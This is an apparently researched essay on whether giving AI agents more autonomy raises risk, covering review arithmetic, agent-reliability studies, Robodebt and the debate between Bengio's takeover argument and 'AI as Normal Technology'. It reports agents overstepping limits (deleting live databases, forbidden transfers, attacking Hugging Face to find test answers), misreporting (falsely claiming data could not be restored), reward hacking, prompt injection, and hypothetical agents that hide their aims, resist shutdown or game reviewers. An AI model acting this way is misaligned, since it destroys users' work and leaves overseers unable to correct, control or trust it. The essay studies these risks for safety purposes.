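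An agent may also connect the stages, whereas the calculation assumes that a person's result at one stage is unrelated to her chances at the next. For example, an agent that describes an applicant as a "poor communicator" after reading her résumé may still have that phrase in its prompt when it scores her answers. If this reduced group B's later pass rates to 75% and 70%, only 42% would get through and the ratio would fall to 0.58. The connection could also have the opposite effect. If the model gives low scores to the same people every time, most of them will be gone after the first stage and the later stages will remove few others. In the extreme case, the ratio would stay at 0.89. Only a test of the whole process can show which happens.

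An agent may also add stages that nobody planned. An instruction to "fill six slots" does not specify whether the agent should search the web for information about applicants. IBM's catalogue includes the risk that agents discriminate through the sources they consult and the way they select them. An auditor can examine three fixed filters in advance, but if an agent adds a fourth, someone has to find that decision in the record afterwards. This is a new route to discrimination, and it makes testing before release less reassuring.

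### Six harms compared

The answers to the same questions differ among the harms that people mention most often. In this table, "new" means new with agents, compared with a chatbot or ordinary software.

| Harm | New kind? | New route? | Larger or faster? | Newly noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | Sometimes, through sources or steps the agent selects | Yes, if it acts on many people unchecked | No |
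| False output | No | Yes, when a false statement becomes an action | Yes, if later steps rely on it | No |
| Privacy leaks | No | Yes, when the agent moves data between tools | Yes, if it has wide access | No |
| Prompt injection | No | Only partly, since some chatbots are exposed too | Yes, because the agent can act on the planted text | Partly |
| Interacting agents | Mostly no | Yes, when agents pass instructions to one another | Yes, if one failure sets off others | Partly |
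| Loss of control | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |

When an agent produces false output, an invented detail can go straight into a command. Li and colleagues identify incorrect details, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, as the most common way that agents misuse tools. A clerk can make the same mistake, and so can a chatbot if someone copies its answer into a payment form. An agent removes that person's chance to notice the error.

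One of the IBM developers described how an agent could leak private data without an attacker. The agent could read a confidential sales database and use Google Search, which was not approved to receive that data. Each tool was harmless enough alone, but an agent that used both might put a customer's details into a search, so the developer's team prevented it from combining them. Employees have pasted secrets into search engines for years, so the harm is old, but someone now has to consider every pair of tools an agent can use.

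Prompt injection is a way of causing harms such as theft, fraud or leaks, rather than a kind of harm itself. Programmers know a similar fault from databases, where text typed into a web form can run as a command. Li and colleagues note that chatbots with web search are also exposed to planted instructions, but those instructions can do more with an agent. A hidden line in a résumé could make a system that only scores applications give an applicant an undeserved 95, but it could make an agent send him everyone else's application.

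The case for novelty looks stronger when agents interact. Li and colleagues describe some risks, including collusion and failures that spread from one agent to another, as entirely absent when agents work alone. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. Other agents act on the alert and shut down parts of the company's network, causing an outage.

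A single agent cannot collude with anyone, so comparing groups of agents with a single agent is not a very informative way to judge whether collusion is a new harm. Companies have formed cartels, and automated trading programs have reacted to one another, without language models. These are better comparisons, and most multi-agent harms look familiar beside them. The new route for harm is that agents can exchange instructions in ordinary language, so a malicious instruction that gets past one agent may reach the rest.

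Loss of control is the best candidate for a new kind of harm. People can lose the ability to stop software only if it keeps acting, and a chatbot without tools stops once it has answered. Computer worms have long met this condition, spreading against the wishes of the people whose machines they infected, but a typical worm follows steps that its author wrote. An agent might respond to an attempt to stop it with a step that nobody wrote. Li and colleagues include self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown among the risks of autonomy.

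Whether this counts as a new kind of harm depends on the agent's ability to respond to attempts to stop it, which is a matter of agency as much as autonomy. If a hiring assistant keeps sending letters because nobody can find the off switch, the problem is an old one that better labelling would fix. But an assistant that found another mailbox after the manager closed the first would be doing something that neither a chatbot nor a mail program does.

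## Why would more autonomy mean more risk?

A hiring assistant that finds another mailbox after its manager closes the first is an extreme case, but most of the reasons to worry about autonomy also apply to assistants that never do anything so strange. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who chairs an international review of AI safety, said, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The added risk depends on what that oversight would have prevented.

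### What can go wrong without a check

When the version of the hiring assistant that acts on its own sends a wrong rejection, the applicant is the first person to see it and can't tell that it is a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared under Bengio with help from more than 100 experts, says that agents' failures can do more harm than a chatbot's partly because people have fewer chances to intervene. Removing the human check makes little difference if the person doing it approved everything anyway.

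Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because a wrong detail stays in the prompt and shapes what the model produces next. Suppose the assistant misreads a closing date of March 13 as March 3. It rejects everyone who applied in between, finds that it has too few candidates for six slots, and invites weaker applicants to fill them. Every later step is reasonable given the wrong date. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this compounding among five features that set agents' risks apart from those of earlier AI systems. Agents can correct some of their own errors, because a command that fails usually returns an error message and the model can try again. The errors that remain tend to be actions that appear to succeed, such as sending a rejection to the wrong person.

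An agent that has to finish a job without asking needs its accounts and passwords in advance. Autonomy and permissions therefore tend to grow together, although an employer can separate them by giving an agent a long unsupervised job inside a sandbox. Each extra account is one more thing a mistake can damage. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". That agent might only disrupt an afternoon's work if it has access to one folder, but it might stop work for the whole company if it has access to a shared drive.

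Wide access also makes an agent worth attacking. Language models do not reliably separate their owners' instructions from other text in the prompt, and agents routinely read text written by strangers. The more emails and résumés an agent reads with nobody watching, the more chances an attacker has to plant an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A recruiter who had to approve the step "forward all applications to this address" would probably refuse. Unlike an accident, prompt injection is deliberate. An attacker can try fifty wordings and aim the best one at the step where it will do the most damage, so an agent's ordinary error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

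Speed makes review difficult even for an employer who wants it. If a recruiter needed two minutes to check each of the 2,900 rejection letters that the assistant wrote overnight, the job would take her about twelve working days, so she will probably skim them. Syed and colleagues define an agentic system partly by this mismatch, in which people oversee the work much less often than the software acts. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and warn that a small mistake can cascade because agents act quickly across many systems at once. Of all these problems, speed may be the easiest to fix. If the mail program held every rejection for two days, the recruiter could check a sample and cancel the batch if it looked wrong.

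Sometimes the software makes no ordinary mistake but does well at something nobody wanted. Chan and colleagues describe a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game. It left the course and kept driving in circles, which earned a high score without finishing the race. Similarly, a hiring assistant trained to fill interview slots might learn to invite people who always accept, such as those with no other offers. Although the calendar would be full and the emails polite, a recruiter who approved each invitation might see the pattern within a week. An unsupervised assistant could continue for a year.

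### How much is review worth?

For accidents, some simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer might help. Let p be the chance that an agent makes an error at any one step, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and n the number of steps. An error gets past the reviewer at a given step with probability p(1 − c), so the step ends well with probability 1 − p(1 − c). If the steps are independent, we multiply that number by itself n times to get the chance that the whole job ends well. The chance of at least one uncaught error is the remainder:

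1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

| Error rate per step (p) | Share of errors caught (c) | Steps (n) | Chance of at least one uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1,000 | 63% |

An unreviewed agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors reduces the chance of an uncaught one to 9.5%. A reviewer who catches only 30%, perhaps because she has hundreds of approvals to get through, reduces it only to 50%. A company's promise of "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the company can say what share of errors that human catches.

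A model that makes a tenth as many errors reaches the same 9.5% without a reviewer. Capability can therefore replace review in the case of accidents, which is a serious argument for letting good agents work alone. But people tend to give better agents longer jobs, and taking ten times as many steps cancels out almost all of a tenfold drop in errors.

The formula simplifies real work in two ways. It counts a typo and a leaked database as one error each, so it measures how often something goes wrong but not how badly. It also treats the steps as independent. When one mistake makes others more likely, errors cluster. For the same average error rate, more jobs finish without errors than the formula predicts, but the jobs that go wrong contain more of them. Reviewers' oversights probably cluster too, because a mistake the model fails to catch may also be hard for a tired recruiter to spot.

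Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how predictable agents are. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and ran each task five times. Their consistency score is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds at a task or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, so an employer who sees an agent do a job well once learns rather little about how well it will do the job the next time.

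Over 24 months of new releases, the models' overall reliability improved only slightly, while their accuracy rose much more. The exact scores are dated because the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the most capable. The customer service set was also small, with 26 tasks after the researchers left out those with known errors.

They found that, on the general assistant tasks, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had become worse. This matters to a reviewer with little time, who needs to know which steps to check and would naturally ask the agent how confident it is. If she can check one step in ten and has to pick at random, she will catch about 10% of the errors, which leaves a 60% chance of an uncaught error in the 100-step job. If the agent's stated confidence led her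 to nine errors out of ten, the chance would be 9.5% for the same amount of work.

The results on rule-breaking were more encouraging. In the customer service tasks, the newest models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and serious violations were rare. The most common errors were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave these results out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

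### Why a wrong goal is different

The argument that capability can replace review assumes that better models make fewer errors and that the reviewer's success does not depend on the model. Both assumptions may be false when a system pursues a goal nobody intended.

The assistant that invites people who always accept makes no errors by the standard of its training. A more capable version would predict acceptances better and write more persuasive invitations, so its measured error rate would fall while the employer's new recruits got worse. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They retell a story, probably untrue, about a factory that made tiny, useless nails to meet a quota set by number, then huge, useless ones when the quota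 changed to weight. A better-run factory would have met either quota sooner, but its nails would still have been useless.

Review also works differently for wrong goals than for accidents. Each extra step can bring an accident that the reviewer misses, but a wrong goal affects the whole job, so she gets another chance to notice it at every step. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of spotting the wrong goal at each step would have a 97% chance of spotting it within ten steps. Even mediocre review is therefore useful against a goal as plainly wrong as driving a boat in circles.

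Having a person approve each step prevents harm only if the harmful steps look wrong individually. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Each rent it set might have seemed ordinary, so a person approving them one at a time could have missed the overall effect.

Review fails most seriously if the system can predict what the reviewer will approve and chooses its steps to pass. Her catch rate then falls towards zero for the actions that matter most, which does not tend to happen with accidental errors. Greater capability would make such a system better at passing review, not make review unnecessary, which is why a falling error rate does not reassure everyone.

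### From a wrong goal to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues argue that this problem could end with people losing control of AI altogether. They are mainly concerned with future agents that are better than people at almost everything. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Companies and governments will build such agents, because profit and national rivalry reward them for it.
2. Developers will fail to give the agents exactly the goals that people want.
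3. Almost any goal will give a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources and influence.
4. Because people might switch it off, the agent will hide its aims until it can act on them safely.
5. It will eventually prevail, because people cannot keep a balance of power with something much more capable than they are.

The forecast that companies will build very capable agents looks stronger than it did in 2025. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described agents as unable to work alone for long periods, but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some experts cited in the report think AI will never have the abilities needed to escape control. A more modest objection is that people can build such systems without putting them in charge of anything important. Chan and colleagues expect strong commercial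 and military pressure to hand over control, but insist that this is a collective human decision and is not inevitable.

The claim that an agent can learn the wrong goal has good experimental support, at least on a small scale. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. But this mistake made the agent useless, not dangerous. Laws and contracts are imprecise too, and courts and complaints repair much of the damage. Bengio and colleagues reply that loopholes matter more when a more capable agent is looking for them. This is plausible, but nobody knows how closely an agent's goals must match the intended ones to be safe. Aviation regulators aim for less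 than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are still far from measuring risk that precisely.

The step from goals to self-preservation is more doubtful. An agent cannot achieve most goals once it is switched off, so staying on is useful. But software will act on that fact only if it plans far enough ahead and keeps its goal for long enough. If a hiring assistant's goal is to fill six slots, staying on after it fills the sixth does not help it achieve that goal.

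Bengio and colleagues give a stronger version of this step for systems trained by reward. They compare such a system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When the bear is fully grown, it can take the fish. Similarly, an agent might take over the computer that records its rewards, then try to stop anyone from interfering. They cite a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, this is the best policy for an agent that maximises its long-term reward. But the result describes an ideal agent. Training may instead produce an agent with habits that earned rewards in the past and no plan to maximise them. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which more training by reward made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown. They caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

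Bengio and colleagues can cite laboratory tests in which models deceived people, often after instructions or clues that made deception more likely. Some sceptical experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues answer that if developers remove only the deception they can see, they may be selecting for systems that hide it better. But almost any result can then fit the theory, because apparently honest behaviour might be concealment. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Bengio and colleagues think such methods may detect deception but cannot certify its absence.

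The claim that the agent would prevail rests partly on the attacker's advantage. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that releases a dangerous virus, and point out that people would need months or years to test and produce a vaccine, even with help from friendly AI systems. They think it is futile to predict the exact route to a takeover, just as nobody can predict the moves a chess program will use to win. The comparison is not quite fair, because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI system starts on computers that people own and can disconnect. Bengio and colleagues would answer that internet access alone gives a system great reach, since the head of an organisation could now run it entirely remotely.

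All five steps of the argument must hold, so moderate doubts about each one combine into a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 33%. At 50% per step, the result would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood as unknown, although they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%. Even a 3% chance of permanently losing control would be alarming, so someone can think the argument is probably wrong and still take it seriously.

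### Is it really autonomy that matters?

Autonomy plays a smaller part in this argument than the public debate might suggest. Bengio and colleagues think a system must combine intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to it, to pose these dangers. They do not separately list how often a person checks its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly names capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity. The setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are and what access and permissions the AI has. Bengio led both projects, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does show that some of the people most worried about agents do not think a lack of supervision is enough to cause a catastrophe.

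For more ordinary harms, we can compare autonomy with its rivals by changing one factor at a time in the hiring assistant.

| Factor | What a change in this factor alone can do | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A recruiter who reads the letters can stop a wrong rejection | Harm from biased scores that a recruiter follows |
| Capability | A better model misreads fewer résumés, but also pursues a bad target more effectively | Harm from very simple software |
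| Permissions | Without a mailbox, the assistant cannot send anything | Why one of two agents with the same mailbox does more damage |
| Stakes | A wrong rejection can cost someone a job, while a wrong room booking costs a few minutes | Why nobody caught the error |
| Institutions | An applicant can appeal to someone with the time and authority to reverse the decision | Harm that nobody can undo |

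The risk is closer to the product of these factors than to their sum. An agent with no access to anything important can run unsupervised for months and do almost no harm. Once it has access to a payroll or a list of benefit claimants, an unchecked action can seriously harm someone. Autonomy therefore predicts risk well among systems that already have power over something important, but poorly across software in general.

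### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, shows how much harm software can do with almost no capability. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find and recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The software compared the fortnightly income people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. When the figures did not match and the person did not give an explanation the system accepted, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

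Many people on benefits earn different amounts each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing and needed benefits. The scheme would then treat her as having hidden A$13,000 of income during that time and owing the government money.

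The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, and it collected about A$751 million. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

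Critics of the hype about agents can reasonably cite Robodebt as evidence. The software had no language model, made no plans and pursued no goal of its own. It did simple division, so a regulator that looked only for sophisticated agents would have missed it.

The scheme also supports researchers' worry about missing checks. Before Robodebt, government staff investigated roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. Automation let the government send about that many letters every week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Staff checking the woman's records would have seen that she earned nothing in the second half of the year.

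Neither reading is complete. Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough, because a reviewer told to apply the same averaging rule would have approved the same false debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful, and officials went ahead anyway. The arithmetic about independent errors also does not apply, since one bad rule produced all the false debts. Institutions explain why the rule existed and lasted for years, while the loss of human checks helps explain how it reached so many people so quickly.

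### "AI as Normal Technology"

Robodebt fits well with the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect institutions to decide most of what AI does to society. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that treating it as a separate species is a mistake. The word does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They consider "superintelligent" AI, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

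In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge Bengio and colleagues' argument on several points. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would give people time to find and correct problems. They want organisations to control it with familiar methods such as limited permissions, audits and monitoring. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so one with badly wrong goals would probably fail early. For catastrophic risks, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures. In a post the following month, they argued that AI will not cross a capability threshold that suddenly transforms its effects.

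*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to concluding that AI resembles earlier technologies. The effects might be gradual only at first. The reply also rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, although it accepts that some of their policies may be right for other reasons. Much depends on whether success in minor jobs is good evidence about major ones. It is good evidence if a system's mistakes are random, but a system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until the stakes are higher. The rapid spread of personal agents in 2026 also gives people less time to learn from minor jobs than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested, at least for consumer products.

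Narayanan and Kapoor's later work on agents brings them closer to the safety researchers. In their reliability study with Rabanser, they recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. They explain that programming assistants became popular despite their errors because a person usually reviewed the code before it took effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts on its own. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent out of a sandbox, much as regulators certify aircraft before they enter service.

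That recommendation does not depend on any view about superintelligence. Under it, more autonomy would require better evidence, and an agent could be given more freedom if it made fewer mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent and accurate about its own abilities while pursuing a goal its user did not intend. For example, a hiring assistant could get an excellent score even if it invited the wrong people every time, as long as it did so for the same reason and was rightly confident that they would accept.

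## What has happened when agents were given more freedom?

The cleanest test of whether autonomy raises risk would vary only autonomy. An employer could give the same 1,000 applications to two copies of the hiring assistant, with the same model, instructions and mailbox. A recruiter would have to approve each letter from one copy before it was sent, while the other copy would send its letters unchecked. The employer would compare the two copies' wrong rejections and leaked addresses, and how much damage each error did. Repeating the test with a better model or access to fewer accounts would show how much capability and permissions matter.

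No published experiment seems to have compared the same working agent under different levels of human supervision, with real consequences. A few studies come close, but most of them use the same model throughout and change its tools, its rules or the software around it without changing the level of human supervision.

### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) had two models handle payments at a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same prompts in two roles, as a chatbot without tools and as an agent that could move money, for 1,500 runs in all. Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules as a chatbot, but as an agent it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of runs, depending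 on how the request was framed. In one example, the chatbot declined to move $2,000, while the agent sent $1,000 twice.

The chatbot could not move money, so its rate of forbidden transfers had to be zero. A fairer comparison is between what the chatbot advised and what the agent did. That gap is still wide for Llama but narrower for the other model, Mistral 7B. When the request described an emergency, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of runs as a chatbot and broke the rules in 18% as an agent. Both models are old and much weaker than the models companies now sell as agents.

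*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) compared the answers of nine small open models when they fetched a web page with a tool and when the same text was already in the prompt, formatted as if a tool had returned it. It scored only what the models wrote. Eight gave more harmful answers when they fetched the page themselves, although one of those differences could easily be chance. The effect was real but small, with the largest gap at 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

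Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 requests for harmful help with chemistry to four newer OpenAI models, first directly and then inside five agent systems built for scientific research. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plain requests on its own and 72% inside one of the systems. Inside another, it complied no more often than on its own. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four, showed no increase on plain requests in any system. But when an attacking program kept rewording the requests, its compliance rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the system. The researchers do not know whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated model calls caused the increases.

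These three experiments give buyers a good reason to test the whole agent, not just its base model. They are weaker evidence about autonomy because none varied how often a person checked the agent's work.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) kept an agent's tools the same and separately varied the pressure to finish a task, the state of the agent's rules, and whether it had an opportunity to do something forbidden. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that agents overstepped their limits in 55% of runs when the rules had degraded and there was an opportunity, and in fewer than 10% under any other combination of those two conditions. In further tests, restoring the original rule cut the rate from 62% to zero, although the agents still had the same tools and opportunities. When software shortened a long prompt and dropped the rule from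 it, the rate was 87%. An agent's behaviour can therefore change sharply when a rule is lost, even if its autonomy stays the same.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) restricted what an agent could do without confirmation. With the restrictions, the agent completed 23 of 25 business tasks. Without them, it completed 17, failed six and caused unsafe outcomes in two. However, the restricted agent also received more useful error messages, and poor error messages explain the other version's six failures. The two unsafe outcomes are better evidence that the limits helped, though two cases out of 25 are not many.

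The study that comes closest to varying only the supervision used a scripted agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds oversee the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

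The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. But people had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Most of these actions therefore happened even though someone could have refused them, which weakens the result as evidence that more checking means less harm. Because the agent followed a script, the experiment did not test whether a real agent would have tried another route after a refusal.

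### "Agents of Chaos"

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents far more freedom than most companies would and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them (*Agents of Chaos*). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging services, long-term memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

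Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its computer, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. The virtual computers kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files.

The paper describes eleven cases of failure. In one, a tester who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to set up the email again. The same agent gave another outsider a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine after he claimed to be in a hurry. A different agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but sent the whole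 email, including the number, when asked for it. In another case, a tester told two agents to answer each other, and they were still exchanging messages nine days later.

Some attacks failed, such as when an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, because one clear case is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Twenty specialists looking for faults will find some that ordinary users would rarely encounter and others that a criminal would find quickly.

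The study had no comparison group of closely supervised agents, so it cannot show that autonomy caused the failures, and its details suggest that permissions mattered more. People started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, partly because the scheduling software was faulty, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. In the case of the secret, the agent asked for confirmation before it wiped the email setup, and someone who was not the owner approved the step twice. Another approval step would not have helped unless the software also checked that the person approving had the authority to do so.

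### How people supervise agents at work

If the owners had approved every outgoing message, they would probably have stopped the list of 124 emails. It is less clear whether they would still have been reading carefully after a month. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code and can see how people use it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the settings. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.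 Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that interpretation. It is plausible, but an interruption does not mean that someone caught a dangerous action. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

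To see how risky the work was, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or around 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in very simple ones (87%).

The ratings also suggest that people give agents the most freedom where little is at stake. On scales from 1 to 10, sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If that pattern is general, comparing accident rates would make autonomy look safer than it is, because the agents with the most autonomy would be doing the least risky tasks. The risk ratings are a model's estimates of what could go wrong rather than a record of what did. The company also could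 not see whether its customers reviewed the results later.

By August 2026, Anthropic was less confident in human approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. In an experiment, the company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

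A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% is only slightly better than no reviewer. In the earlier example of a 100-step job with a 1% error rate per step, such a reviewer would lower the chance of an uncaught error only from 63% to 58%, while a check that caught 89% of errors would lower it to about 10%. These numbers are only a guide, because ordinary mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than the commands in the experiment. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had less to lose than they would on their own projects.

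Anthropic also looked at real sessions, but only ones its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer the automatic check, because business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes.

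Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that an automatic check is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection.

If the results hold up, they complicate the claim that autonomy means risk. Claude Code became more autonomous because people approved fewer steps, but another program took over the checking, so it still had some oversight. The data also suggest that human reviewers are more useful for checking plans than single actions. People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

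Smaller studies suggest that people approving actions out of fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised programming agents, and many ran tests and inspected the results. They still missed hidden defects because their tests didn't cover them, and they were about as confident on tasks where they missed more defects as on tasks where they missed fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 30.8% of surveyed software workers reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Those interviewed tended to supervise the agent less closely as they came to trust it.

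### Three incidents

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

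Similar accidents have continued. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the programming tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. In late 2026, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Months of work were lost, which suggests that there was no usable backup.

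The largest incident happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The company launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attackers were looking for the test's answers. METR (2026), another research organisation that investigated the incident, took no payment from OpenAI but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run its experiments.

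Ordinary bad engineering explains much of what happened. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this appears to have motivated the cheating. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on the message board if no model had ever solved it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a customer of another company had left open a system that let anyone on the internet run code, and the agents used it to launch their attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

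| Incident | Autonomy | Permissions | Ordinary engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | No one had to approve the deletion | The agent could change live data | Test and live databases were not kept apart |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Large numbers of agents ran without step-by-step approval | The test environment had a way out to the internet | Impossible tasks, missed warnings and another company's customer's open system |
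| Television show, 2026 | The agent reportedly worked unsupervised | It could delete the finished season | Apparently no usable backup |

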